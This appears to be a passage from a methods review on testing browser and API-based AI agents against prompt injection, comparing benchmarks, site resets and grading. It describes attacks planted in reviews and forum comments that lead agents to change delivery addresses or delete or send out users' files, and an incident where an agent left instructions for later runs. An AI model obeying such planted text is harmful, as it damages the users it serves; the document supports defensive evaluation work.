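AgentDojo has no websites, so the agent has no pages to look at, buttons to click or browser session. Its functions do change a simulated inbox or bank account, and its checks inspect the result, so Evtimov and colleagues' objection that the agent's tool calls are never executed seems too strong. We can learn about the model and its defences from AgentDojo, but little about the browser part of a harness, so it suits API-based agents better than browser agents.

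Its tasks are also static, like those that Wang and colleagues' survey criticised. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same type, addresses this. It pairs 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life with 28 attacker goals to give 560 cases. Every case requires the agent to plan as it goes and includes helpful instructions that the agent should follow.

*WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's actions through the web pages it visits. When the agent clicks a marked button or types in a marked box, the page reports the action. Many other tests need access to the agent's internal logs or require developers to rewrite the agent, which is impossible with a commercial browser. To use WebTrap Park, a developer applies for access, receives a list of tasks and runs the agent on their own machine. The Fudan University team serves the pages, with a separate container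 (an isolated copy of the site) for each task.

The 1,226 tasks combine and extend earlier collections and cover harmful user requests, prompt injection and deceptive page design. This is the largest set here and probably the easiest to use, but testers cannot change the sites. An attack that makes the agent give the user a misleading answer, without clicking or typing anything, would presumably go unrecorded.

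The score is 100% minus the attack success rate, with no correction for capability failures. With GPT-4o, Agent-E scored 77.41% and Skyvern 61.67%. *Harness Matters* made that correction and found the same order.

RedTeamCUA extends the test to the user's computer. Liao and colleagues connected three self-hosted sites to a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system. One site is WebArena's forum, and the other two are a file-sharing service and a chat service from another benchmark, TheAgentCompany. A user might ask the agent to install software by following advice on the forum, where a comment mixes the real steps with a harmful one. The harmful step can lead the agent to delete files on the user's machine or send them to the attacker.

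There are nine user tasks and 24 attacker goals. The user's request can be vague or detailed, and the attack can be in ordinary language or in code, which makes four variants of each pair of task and goal, or 864 cases in total. The attacker may write only where an ordinary user could. The software plants the attack text directly in the site's database, so in principle an API-based agent would find it too. This makes the method better than DoomArena's for comparing both types of agent.

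Liao and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the attack, which made it look safer than it was. They added a setting that starts the agent on that page. The ordinary setting, in which the agent has to find the page itself, is closer to real use. In that setting, recent models navigate well enough to encounter the attacks, which succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% against Opus 4.6. The team chose attacks that fit the user's request, so these rates reflect conditions unfavourable to the agent.

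### One environment or two

| Environment | Sites or tools | Self-hosted or live | Number of tasks | Kinds of attack | Measures recorded without additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Shop, shop administration, GitLab, forum, map | Self-hosted | 812 | None | Task success |
| WASP | GitLab, forum | Self-hosted | 84 cases from 4 user tasks | Text in posts, issues and comments | Attack success; task success under attack |
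| AgentDojo (version 1.2.1) | Functions for email, calendar, files, banking, travel and Slack | Simulated on the tester's machine | 949 cases from 97 user tasks | Text in the data that tools return | Attack success; task success with and without attacks |
| DoomArena | Those of the environment it is added to | Depends on that environment | Existing tasks, including 114 from WebArena's forum and 192 from its shop | Adverts, pop-ups, poisoned reviews and catalogues, malicious users | Attack success; task success with and without attacks |
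| SecureWebArena | Shop, shop administration, GitLab, forum, Wikipedia, classified ads | Self-hosted | 330 | Jailbreaks, direct and indirect injection, pop-ups, adverts, distractions | Attack success, at three stages |
| WebTrap Park | Web pages that record clicks and typing | Hosted by its developers | 1,226 | Harmful requests, prompt injection, deceptive design | Attack success |
| RedTeamCUA | Forum, file sharing, chat and an Ubuntu desktop | Self-hosted | 864 cases from 9 user tasks | Text in posts, messages and files | Attack success; task success under attack as a secondary result |

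None of these environments records cost as a standard measure, so the tester has to add it. None of them runs on the open web either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies WASP as live, but WASP's sites are copies on the researchers' own servers.

The gaps in the last column are typical. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measured only safety. Twelve also reported task success separately, three combined safety and task success in a single score, and one tested whether agents refuse legitimate requests. The three with a combined score include ST-WebAgentBench, which counts a task as complete only if the agent also obeyed a set of policies.

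A tester can look for one environment that covers everything or use two, one for task success and one for security. A single environment measures everything under the same conditions, but it usually has too few tasks of some kind. SecureWebArena has thirty indirect injections across six sites, while WASP has more injections but only four user tasks. AgentDojo has many injections and many user tasks, and it may be enough by itself for an agent that works only through tools, but it doesn't test browser use.

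The obvious pair is WebArena for task success and WASP for security. Together they offer 812 varied tasks and 84 attacks with a credible attacker, and both use GitLab and the forum. But their scores come from different tasks. In Evtimov and colleagues' results, an agent with GPT-4o completed 19% of WebArena's GitLab and forum tasks without attacks, and 82% of WASP's user tasks while under attack. The second score is higher because WASP's tasks are much easier, as they say. The pair therefore can't be used to measure how much task success the attacks destroyed, because there is no figure for the agent's success on WASP's tasks without attacks.

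Sometimes the attack tests and the clean tests also use different models. Evtimov and colleagues attacked agents running Claude Sonnet 3.7, but their comparison with clean WebArena tasks includes the older Sonnet 3.5 and not 3.7. Readers who want both results for Sonnet 3.7 have to take its clean task success rate from another source, which probably used a different harness and settings, so the two figures would not describe the same agent.

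A pair can also hide how much a defence reduces task success. An agent can add a thumbs-up to an issue without reading what anyone wrote there, so a defence that hid every comment from the agent would do very well on WASP. The harm would show up only on tasks that depend on comments. WebArena has some of these, such as questions about product reviews, but it lacks tasks whose steps come from a page. A tester would need something like AgentDyn for those.

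Most of this is easy to fix. The tester can run WASP's four user tasks without attacks, several times each, using the same model, harness and defences as in the attacked runs. The difference between the clean and attacked runs shows how much the attacks disrupt the user's tasks, while WebArena measures the agent's general capability. If she has more time, she can plant attacks in WebArena's own tasks, as DoomArena does, so that all the scores come from one large set of tasks. She then has to check that the agent will encounter the planted text in each task.

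For most browser agents, WASP and WebArena with the extra clean runs seem the better choice. A single environment is better when the main question is how much a defence lowers task success, because the answer depends on small differences between scores on the same tasks. Neither WASP nor WebArena lets a tester plant text in a shop review and score the attack, so the kettle example would need DoomArena or the StakeBench attacks.

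Security benchmarks don't all measure the same thing, so the choice of benchmark matters. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. The result was 0.10, which could easily arise by chance. Some disagreement is expected because the four benchmarks cover different risks, including harmful requests from users, and it doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. But we can infer very little from a model's good score on one benchmark about how it would do on the others.

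### Realism, reproducibility and scale

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks for browser agents cannot be realistic, reproducible and large all at once. Live websites are realistic, but they change. Nearly half of the tasks in Mind2Web, an early collection based on real sites, were out of date within two years. Self-hosted copies like WebArena's stay the same, but they lack the cookie notices, pop-ups and slow pages that agents meet on live sites. Both kinds of benchmark take a lot of manual work, which keeps them small.

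The case for self-hosting is stronger in security testing than this comparison suggests. Planting hostile text on a live site could harm real users, and the tester could not reset the site afterwards or inspect its database. However, the tidiness of self-hosted sites is still a limitation, because an agent that has learnt to dismiss every pop-up may react differently to a hostile one than an agent that has never seen any. Li and colleagues report that benchmarks with more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour, but those benchmarks also differ in their attacks and tasks, so realism may not be the cause.

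Several projects in 2026 tried to avoid the trade-off by having AI models build the websites. In WebForge, one agent plans a task, a second builds a site for it, and a third fixes faults and adds nuisances such as cookie notices and delays. A fourth opens the site in a real browser and follows the intended solution to see whether it works. More than a quarter of the 1,260 generated tasks failed this check, leaving 934, so test sites generated without one may contain many faulty tasks. The tasks that passed separate strong models from weak ones. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of them, and the weakest model tested completed 12.7%.

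Each WebForge site is a set of files that opens in a browser without a server. This makes the sites easy to share but awkward for a joint evaluation, because an attacker has no second account from which to post a review and an API-based agent has no programming interface to call. A tester could write hostile text into the files, but would have to invent rules about who may write where, whereas a working copy of GitLab already has such rules.

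Other generators serve mainly to train agents. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that two agents scored much lower on its generated sites than on OSWorld, an established benchmark of desktop tasks: 7.4% against 24.5% for one, and 14.1% against 27.3% for the other. The lower scores may reflect harder tasks, as its developers believe, or faulty ones, and the averages alone cannot separate the two explanations. *WebAnything* (2026) automatically builds working copies of real websites from their addresses, with 12,984 tasks that passed its checks. Training on earlier runs in these copies improved a small model's results on benchmarks including WebArena Verified. This is good evidence that the copies teach useful skills, but it does not show that they are reliable enough for grading agents.

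WebArena's own developers are moving towards evolving test sites with WebArena-Infinity, which the project page describes as "continuous and scalable web agent evaluation in evolving environments". Evolving sites would help because developers can tune agents to any public benchmark, and models may have seen its tasks in training. WebArena's tasks have been public since 2023. But if the sites change between two tests, the tester can't tell whether a new defence improved the agent or the new sites were easier. She would have to save one version of the sites and run every agent on it, with and without attacks, before moving to the next.

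## Running self-hosted sites for the test

A tester using WebArena and WASP needs working copies of their sites that she can reset to the same state hundreds of times. She prepares the copies once by starting the sites, pinning every software version, creating accounts and saving a snapshot. For each run, she plants the attack, lets the agent work, records what happened and restores the snapshot. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a test of whether agents leak private information, automates a similar cycle. Its software starts a fresh container for the agent, resets the services, loads the task's records into them, logs the run, and clears everything before the next one.

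### Preparing the sites

WebArena's sites come as Docker containers, which start in the same way on any machine. The original images were 117 GB for the shop and 155 GB for GitLab. ServiceNow's *Environments*, a documentation page for WebArena Verified, lists newer images of 13.3 GB and 31.6 GB. Adding the forum and the shop administration site brings the total for the newer images to about 56 GB. The map and Wikipedia need large extra downloads, but WASP uses neither.

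A container can be running before the shop inside it is ready to serve pages, and an agent that starts too early will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. ServiceNow's *Environment Control* describes a small program, included in the images, that answers health checks and resets the site on request. The tester should block the agent from the port this program uses, because anyone who opens its dashboard can stop or restart the site. She should also block the agent's browser from the open internet, or an injected instruction could send it to a real website.

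Testers should record the exact versions of Docker, Python, the browser and the software that controls it, as Chow and colleagues do. A Docker image's name can later point to a newer image, so testers should also record the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents. They should record the version of every model used too, including any they didn't choose. When Chow and colleagues ran Baya through the coding tool Claude Code, the tool occasionally called a smaller Claude model for minor jobs.

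Each site needs an account for the user, an ordinary account for the attacker and an administrator's account for checking the results. The tester logs in as the user and saves the cookies so that every run starts signed in. She has to check that the login still works before each run. If it has expired, the agent will get a login page instead of the user's settings, and the attack will fail for a reason unrelated to security. WebArena Verified can also log the agent in through a header sent with each request, which skips the login page. However, some of MUZZLE's attacks made the agent log in to a second site, and testing those requires the ordinary login page.

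She takes the snapshot before any attack text exists so that clean and attacked runs can start from the same state. Docker's command for saving a container leaves out data kept in separate storage volumes, so it is worth changing a few posts and orders, then restoring the snapshot to see whether the changes disappear.

### Planting the attack

The tester now logs in as the attacker and posts the text through the site's own forms. Writing it straight into the database is quicker, and RedTeamCUA does this, but it can produce content that no real user could have posted, such as text too long for the form or code that the site would have removed. Magento, the software behind WebArena's shop, normally holds a customer's review until the shop's staff approve it. If the threat model assumes that the fake review was approved, the tester can approve it herself, but she should report that she did.

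She then opens the page as the user and checks that the text is there. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, has setup scripts that load each task's data and confirm that it arrived. In four of its seven tasks, the scripts then delete the source files. Both steps make sense here too, because an attack that never appeared on the page could be mistaken for a successful defence, and the agent shouldn't be able to read a file that lists the attacks.

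For the clean runs, the attacker's account can post a harmless comment of about the same length in the same place. The clean and attacked pages then differ only in the instruction, and the agent has about the same amount to read on both.

### How one run spoils the next

Suppose the fake kettle review contains an instruction to change the delivery address, and the evaluator checks the address in the shop's database after each run. The tester first runs agent A, which follows the instruction, and then agent B, which ignores it.

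| Run | Address at the start | What the agent does | Address at the end | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | The user's | Obeys the review | The attacker's | Attack succeeded |
| Agent B, without a reset | The attacker's | Ignores the review | The attacker's | Attack succeeded |
| Agent B, after a reset | The user's | Ignores the review | The user's | Attack failed |

If the site isn't reset between runs, the evaluator counts agent A's actions against agent B. It would have scored both agents correctly if B had run first, so B's measured security depends on the order of the runs.

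Leftovers can also make an agent look safer than it is. If an attack on A deleted the user's GitLab project, the same attack on B fails because the project is already gone. Leftovers can lower task success on clean pages too. Suppose a planted review led A to buy the attacker's kettle, and B is then asked, with no attack present, to reorder the user's most recent kettle purchase. B fails the task because it buys the attacker's kettle again.

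Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, demonstrated the effect under controlled conditions. They replayed fixed tool calls in pairs of runs that shared a local service. The first run requested a change, which the service applied either immediately or after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run began with fresh task data. The first run's change altered the second run's score in all 150 pairs with a delay, out of 200 pairs in total. It altered no scores when each run had its own storage, or when the researchers waited for the change to finish, restored the service and checked it before starting the second run.

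The experiment included the delay and the shared service by design, so the figure of 150 doesn't measure how common the problem is. But the delay matters in practice, because a reset may not undo a change that arrives after it. GitLab, for example, deletes projects in a background job. Testers should wait for such jobs to finish before scoring the run or resetting the site.

Casheekar and Tangirala also cite an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where an agent in a cybersecurity test left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used. In a prompt injection test, such instructions would amount to an attack that the testers had not planted.

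In ordinary testing, the tester can save time by resetting sites only after tasks meant to change something. This is unsafe when testing attacks, because an attack may make the agent change the delivery address during a task that only involves reading reviews. After every attacked run, the tester should reset every site the agent could reach.

Some services are difficult to reset. *SCUBA* (2025) tests agents on Salesforce, a business platform that runs on its owner's servers, where a full reset would mean creating a new account for the whole organisation. *SCUBA* instead saves the starting configuration and restores the settings each task is expected to change. This works for ordinary tasks, but a hijacked agent may well change something else.

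### Several copies for speed, one copy for timing

Testing four agents three times each on WASP's 84 cases takes 1,008 runs. If the tester resets the sites for every run and each reset takes a minute, she will spend nearly 17 hours on resets alone. She can't save time by letting several agents share one set of sites, because each would see the others' changes while it worked.

Chow and colleagues solved this with five worker stacks, each a separate set of the WebArena Verified sites in its own containers. They ran at most five tasks at once and reset each worker so that one task could not affect the next. Five stacks would cut the 17 hours to about three and a half. Each stack needs its own ports, storage and saved logins. *AppSci-Bench* separates its parallel copies by starting each under a different project name in Docker Compose, a tool that manages groups of containers.

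*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, cuts costs by having many agents share one copy of a web application, which keeps separate data for each browser cookie. This suits tasks with a single user but is awkward for prompt injection, which needs two users. The application would presumably save the attacker's posts under the attacker's own cookie, so the user's agent would never see them.

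Another option is to make each copy quicker to start. *WEBSERV* (2025) replaces Docker with containers that share storage and duplicate only the blocks of data that change. Its developers report that these containers start in under a second, compared with tens of seconds for a WebArena shop in Docker. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* is less encouraging.

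That 2026 paper describes an attempt to rebuild the WEBSERV set-up for training agents and reports that the set-up was still fragile. For a thousand runs, a few ordinary Docker stacks are probably less trouble.

Parallel runs are fine for measuring success but not speed. To time their agents, Chow and colleagues ran tasks one after another on a single stack. The machine had eight virtual CPUs and 32 GB of memory, and needed no graphics processor because the models ran on their providers' computers. Running five stacks on those eight CPUs would have made pages load more slowly, which could have changed which agent looked faster. Slow pages delay an agent that opens thirty of them much more than one that spends most of its run waiting for the model.

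Running tasks one at a time to measure how long they take is slow. At the average times Chow and colleagues report, a single pass through their 581 WebArena tasks would take Baya about 53 hours and the browser-only reactive agent about 10 hours. A tester can time every agent on the same random sample of tasks and take the success rates from the parallel runs. She should alternate between agents during the timed runs, because a model provider's response times can vary over the day.

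### Recording on the site's side

Makers of commercial agents often don't provide logs, so WebTrap Farm, the test framework Wu and colleagues built for *Harness Matters*, records agents' actions from within the web pages, as WebTrap Park does. Its script monitors the page elements that determine each task's outcome, such as a card number field, and records when the agent triggers a download or grants a permission such as camera access.

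This let them score Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use by the same rules as the open-source agents, without access to either product's internals. The results were also stable, with an average standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points when they repeated the full test three times on six harnesses with two models. They reran any task interrupted by a network error or a provider's rate limit. Testers should do the same, because an interrupted run doesn't show that an agent is secure or that it failed.

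A script in the page records only what happens in that page, so the tester needs other records for some kinds of harm:

| What the agent does | What the page's script records | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a card number in a monitored field | The number and the field | Nowhere else |
| Clicks "Delete", but the site rejects the request | The click, but not the rejection | The site's database |
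| Deletes a project through the programming interface | Nothing | The database and the server's request log |
| Changes something on a different site | Nothing, unless that site has a script too | The other site's database and logs |
| Opens an address on the attacker's site that contains private data | Nothing | The log of a stand-in for the attacker's site |
| Recommends the attacker's kettle in its answer | Nothing | The answer itself |

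API-based agents are the biggest gap for a joint evaluation, because they may never open the page. A trace of the browser's network traffic helps with browser agents that move between sites. *Environment Maps* (2026) saved such traces during its WebArena runs and graded them afterwards. A tester who keeps the traces and later finds a mistake in her evaluator may also be able to regrade the old runs without paying for new ones.

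These records can show that the agent opened the page, but not that the planted text reached the model, because the harness may have dropped it first. A tester using an open-source harness can check by saving everything sent to the model. She usually can't do this with a closed product, and should say so when she reports the result.

### When to add live sites

Self-hosting keeps attacks away from real users and also avoids many of the practical problems of testing on live sites. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) tested one agent on both live and self-hosted sites. On the live sites of the WebVoyager benchmark, they used 590 of the 643 tasks because changes to the sites can make tasks obsolete. CAPTCHAs and IP blocks also interfered with testing, so they routed the agent through changing IP addresses and moved tasks that relied on Google to Bing.

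Their agent completed 97.1% of those live tasks but only 69.6% of WebArena's. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that live sites are easier, but it does show that a live test isn't always harder. The agent that scored 97.1% also had help that most users would not have. Self-hosting caused problems too, and the team had to repair WebArena's map site by hand.

Self-hosted copies leave out bot checks, pages that change overnight, logins that send a code to the user's phone, and most network delay. Chow and colleagues ran the agent, the browser and the sites on one machine, so pages never crossed a real network. Every agent would take longer on live sites, though not by the same amount. A reactive agent in their tests could take up to 30 steps, while a broad product search by one of Baya's programs might fetch up to 100 pages.

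A small live test is worth adding when an agent relies on site-specific preparation. Baya needs a hand-built interface for each site, and somebody has to maintain it as the site changes. A test on frozen copies can't show how often that interface breaks. Live testing also makes sense when two agents score about the same on the copies and a buyer wants to know which one handles bot checks better.

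Thirty harmless tasks with test accounts would be enough to find serious problems. If an agent completes 60% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish agents with similar success rates. The tester should run the agents on the same day and count a run as failed if a bot check stops it, because the user's task would still not be done. She should put any attack text on a private page she owns, never in a real shop's reviews. She should report the live results separately, because nobody will be able to repeat them exactly.

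## Grading browser agents and API agents on the same tasks

After each run, an evaluator, either a short program or a language model, determines whether the agent completed the user's task. An evaluator designed for browser agents can fail an API-based agent that did exactly what the user asked, because the evaluator checks for traces that only a browser leaves. Testers comparing the two kinds of agent have to check the grading before trusting the scores.

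### What WebArena's evaluators look at

WebArena's developers wanted to grade what a run achieved, whatever route it took, since an agent can usually complete a task in several ways. The original benchmark uses three checks:

- The answer check compares the agent's reply with a reference answer.
- The state check inspects the site afterwards, for example to see whether a new forum post exists and has the right text.
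- The address check compares the address of the last page in the browser with the one the task expects.

Andreux and colleagues counted 45 tasks where the answer check requires an exact match and 176 where it only requires the reply to include certain words. An agent asked for a shop's best-selling kettle could pass the second kind of check by listing every kettle in the shop.

WebArena Verified, the curated edition, replaced these checks with two evaluators. The first checks the agent's answer, which must now follow a fixed format. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent reports what kind of work it did (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. The evaluator converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" both count. The second evaluator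 searches a recording of the browser's network traffic for the request the task should produce. It checks the request's address and type, and the code the server sent back.

ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* lists the replacements for the old checks. Answer checks became checks of the formatted answer, state checks became traffic checks, and address checks became a combination of the two.

The new evaluators fix some faults in the original benchmark. If a task requires a figure from a sales report, and the agent opens the report but never gives the figure, the original benchmark could pass the run because the browser had reached the right page. WebArena Verified fails it. Agents must also give a specific reason when a task is impossible, where "N/A" used to be enough, so an agent that refused every task would gain less by doing so. And because the traffic check does not depend on a page's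 layout, site updates are less likely to break it.

However, the traffic check counts a post as created if the browser submitted the right form and the server accepted it, without inspecting the site itself. *WebArena Verified* (2025), the paper that introduced the edition, describes this as verifying the site's back-end state, but the released evaluators use only the agent's response and the recorded traffic, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the software's download page. The result of the traffic check will nearly always match the site's back-end state for a browser agent, but often won't for an API-based agent.

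### What the audits found

Several teams have checked WebArena's tasks by hand and found many mistakes. Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 of the 812 tasks before testing their own agent. The listed answer to one task was 24 orders when the correct number was 21. Other tasks had misspelt instructions or wrong addresses. The corrections raised their agent's score modestly, from 67.4% to 69.6%.

In both cases they had replaced word matching with a majority vote of five judges, all running the language model GPT-4.1. Such judges accept correct answers in unexpected wording, but they also make mistakes, and Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of this kind of grading at 5–10%. In a security test, the agent's answer may also contain the attacker's text, and instructions in that text could lead a judge to pass the run. A fixed rule can be wrong too, but it wouldn't follow those instructions.

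Some instructions were too vague to grade consistently. One task required the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. WebArena Verified now requires the name, state and zip code. ServiceNow illustrates the problem with a long reply from an agent on the public leaderboard, but that agent had found only one of the two airports, so its answer would have been wrong even with a clearer format.

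The most detailed recent audit concerns WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported a human review of runs that the original evaluator had failed. The team tested GPT-5.5 with software that records the agent's progress, with and without written guidance on how to do the tasks, and with a limit of 15 or 25 steps. The reviewers changed a failure to a success only when the site's records, screenshots or final answer showed that the agent had done the task.

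| Setting | Passed by the evaluator | Passed after human review | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, 15 steps | 49 of 165 | 58 of 165 | 9 |
| Guidance, 15 steps | 49 of 165 | 61 of 165 | 12 |
| No guidance, 25 steps | 43 of 165 | 57 of 165 | 14 |
| Guidance, 25 steps | 51 of 165 | 63 of 165 | 12 |

The evaluator missed 47 successes in total, about one in five of those the reviewers recognised. This lowered the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. Some agents gave the right answer in the wrong format, and others made the right change to the site but the evaluator did not detect it. In one run, the agent worked out the driving time of three hours and 24 minutes but failed because it ended the run with an invalid command.

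Errors of this size can also distort comparisons. The evaluator counted 49 successes for the agent without guidance at the shorter step limit and 43 when it had ten more steps. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent harm from the longer limit came from grading errors.

Gan and colleagues did not check the passing runs for failures, so their review could only raise the scores. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had also warned that rule-based evaluators may not always recognise successful runs. But evaluators also pass runs that should fail. *Environment Maps* compared WebArena Verified with checks in the original style and found that the original-style checks had passed some runs with formatting errors or invented answers. Testers who review only the failures will overestimate their agents, so they should also read a sample of the passes.

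WebArena Verified is the most thorough repair so far. Its developers audited all 812 tasks and report about 11% fewer false negatives (completed tasks that the evaluator marks as failed) on the one agent they used for comparison. Chow and colleagues started from its corrected instructions and still judged another 42 tasks unusable. WebArena Verified's harder subset has 137 tasks according to the paper and 258 according to the documentation, so anyone who reports a score on it should list the tasks used.

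### How a correct API run fails

One task on WebArena's GitLab site is "Open my todos page". A browser agent clicks the to-do link in the sidebar, the browser loads an address ending in /dashboard/todos, and the run passes. An API-based agent gets the user's to-do items from GitLab's API and gives the user the list. The run fails because the agent never opened a page, so there is no final address to compare.

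Whether the agent should fail for returning a list when the user asked for a page depends on what she wanted to do with it. Failing the agent is fair if she is at her screen and wants to start ticking items off, but the list is enough if she only wants to know what she has to do. The address check gives the same result in both cases.

The traffic check fails API-based agents in a different way. Suppose a user asks for a new post on the forum. The evaluator looks for a form submission from the browser and a 302 response from the server, which redirects the browser to another page. The API-based agent sends the same text to a different address in a different format. The post appears on the forum, but the recording contains no form submission, so the evaluator fails the run.

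| Check | Browser agent that did the task | API-based agent that did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passes | Passes |
| State of the site | Passes | Passes |
| Final address | Passes | Fails, because it opened no page |
| Browser traffic | Passes | Fails, because it sent a different request |

Letting the API-based agent use a browser in the background doesn't necessarily help. Some of the functions that Baya calls operate a browser, but in a separate session that the benchmark does not record.

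The traffic check can still compare different interfaces, provided they all act through the recorded browser. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna four ways of reading and operating websites and graded them all with WebArena Verified's evaluator. Success rates ranged from 26.4% to 67.9%. The interface with the lowest rate saves pages as plain text, which often leaves out the buttons and form fields an agent needs. Working from saved copies may also send fewer requests through the browser. Before attributing such a low score to the interface, a tester should read some of the failed runs to see whether the agent failed the task or completed it without leaving recorded traffic.

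### Baya's remedy

Chow and colleagues needed to grade Baya, which writes a program of function calls in advance, alongside reactive agents that use a browser. They used the corrected instructions from WebArena Verified but kept the original benchmark's grading method.

They kept the answer and state checks, which work for any agent, and corrected the reference answers by hand where necessary. For the forum post, the evaluator checks whether the post is on the forum, regardless of how it got there.

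They turned the address checks into questions. For each task, they went to the expected page, found something that appears only there, and required the agent to report it. For the to-do page, a suitable question might be "What is the title of the top item on the list?" An agent can answer it by opening the page or calling the API, but not by guessing.

These questions are easy to write badly. If the answer is in a banner that the page displays but the API doesn't return, the API agent again fails unfairly. If the answer also appears in the site's search results, a browser agent can pass without finding the right page. The safest choice is a fact that the site stores in its database and shows only on the target page.

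An agent got credit if it satisfied any evaluator that applied to the way it worked. The evaluation did not use traffic checks for Baya. The reactive agents could pass either by the common checks or by WebArena Verified's evaluator, if the browser's traffic showed that they had completed the task.

Finally, they cut the 623 single-site tasks to 581 by dropping 42 that had ambiguous or incomplete instructions or that even a fully capable browser agent could not complete reliably. They also excluded 31 tasks that involve more than one site.

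### Is the grading fair to both?

The rule about credit helps the reactive agents by giving them, but not Baya, a second chance to pass when the common checks fail them. Baya still completed more tasks overall, so the second evaluator can't explain its lead. But the rule may overstate the reactive agents' success. Suppose one of them publishes the right post and then overwrites the text while trying to improve it. The traffic check can pass the run because of the first request, although the state check would fail it. Testers who adopt this rule should report how many runs passed only by the second evaluator, and read some of them.

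The exclusions are harder to judge because Chow and colleagues chose them and also built one of the agents. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of the 581 tasks, and the better of the two reactive agents completed 66.7%. If the 42 excluded tasks were restored, and Baya failed all of them while the reactive agent passed them all, Baya would still lead by about 72.5% to 69%. That assumption is unrealistically unfavourable to Baya, since Chow and colleagues dropped many of these tasks for being impossible or too vague for anyone to complete.

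The result is less certain for a single model. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Baya led by only 14 tasks, so the choice of exclusions could have determined which agent came first.

The reasons Chow and colleagues give for excluding tasks also don't account for a gap of 32 in the starting count. They start from 623 single-site tasks, while the figures in *Environment Maps* add up to 655 on the same four sites. If Baya had failed all 74 missing tasks and the reactive agent had completed them, the reactive agent would have finished slightly ahead, at about 70.5% to 69%. That is very unlikely. On the forum, where the final set includes all 106 tasks, Baya beat both reactive agents by at least 39.6 percentage points with every model, so exclusions cannot explain that lead. A published list of the dropped tasks, with a reason for each, would settle the matter.

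Chow and colleagues left out tasks that ask the agent to draft a message without submitting it, because the evaluator has nothing to inspect. This exclusion hides a real difference between agents. The draft exists only in the browser, so an agent that uses only the API may be unable to produce it. Yet many users will want an agent to fill in a form and let them check it before it's submitted. It's reasonable to leave these tasks out of a combined score, but the tester should say that only the browser agent can do them.

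Teams also drop tasks for practical reasons. Kim and colleagues excluded 23 because they couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the tasks need, which left 789. *Environment Maps* reports results on all 812. Scores on these different sets are not directly comparable.

A tester can avoid most of these arguments by deciding on the exclusions before she runs any agent. She should test the evaluators at the same time. She can complete a sample of tasks by hand, doing each task once in the browser and once through the API, and confirm that both runs pass. Then she can confirm that the evaluators fail a run that did nothing and a run that stopped just before the final step.

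### When the API cannot do the task

Fair grading is not enough if the API-based agent lacks the functions for a task. A site's programming interface consists of endpoints, each of which performs one operation, such as returning a list of posts. WebArena's forum has only 16 endpoints. They are enough for 33% of the forum's 129 tasks, according to Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. The interface offers no way to vote or to reply to a post, for instance. (Their 129 is higher than the usual count of 106, apparently because they counted tasks that involve two sites once for each site.)

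GitLab has 1,028 endpoints, but some actions, such as generating a token for an RSS feed, are still possible only on its web pages. Agents also can't always use the endpoints that do exist. The shop's product search endpoint needs the exact title, so it fails when a user describes a makeup removal kit she bought one summer. The shop's documentation lists product options as optional, but a request to add shoes to the basket fails without a size.

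Chow and colleagues filled these gaps with browser scripts. For each missing operation, they wrote a fixed sequence of steps in Playwright, a browser automation tool, and wrapped it as a function with defined inputs and outputs. One function takes a search phrase, types it into the shop's search page, and returns the names, prices and ratings of the products it finds. The agent calls the function as it would a real endpoint and never interacts with the page. Chow and colleagues also wrote notes on each site's peculiarities, such as which information the agent must look up first.

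The score partly reflects this preparation. Chow and colleagues looked for missing operations that were relevant to the tasks, so their functions cover WebArena's tasks much better than they would cover a new user's requests. A stricter test would have somebody write the functions after seeing only half the tasks, then grade the agent on the other half.

The size of each function also affects how hard a task is. On the shop's website, a customer can reorder an item by finding the order and clicking "Reorder". Through the shop's endpoints, an agent has to look up the customer's ID, find the order, create a basket, add the item, supply the delivery and billing details, and submit the new order. Wrapping all these steps in a single function makes the task easy, because the person who wrote the function has already worked out most of them. Piet and colleagues also warn that a single checkout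 function could silently choose the delivery and payment options. A report on an API-based agent should therefore list its functions and identify any that are browser scripts.

A comparison also needs a control, because otherwise the functions alone could explain the whole result. Chow and colleagues gave one of the two reactive agents the same function descriptions and notes as Baya. Differences between that agent and Baya then come mainly from how they plan, and comparing the two reactive agents shows mainly what the functions add.

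*Beyond Browsing* showed in 2024 that such access helps. On WebArena, API-based agents and hybrid agents that could use both the API and the browser completed more tasks than agents that read only the browser's accessibility tree. API coverage and documentation varied greatly from site to site. The study's models are long out of date, so its exact scores are now of historical interest, but the general finding still held in 2026. Chow and colleagues' reactive agent completed more tasks with API access than without it with each of three newer models, although API access brought no improvement on the forum with any of them.

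### Tasks that an agent can plan in advance

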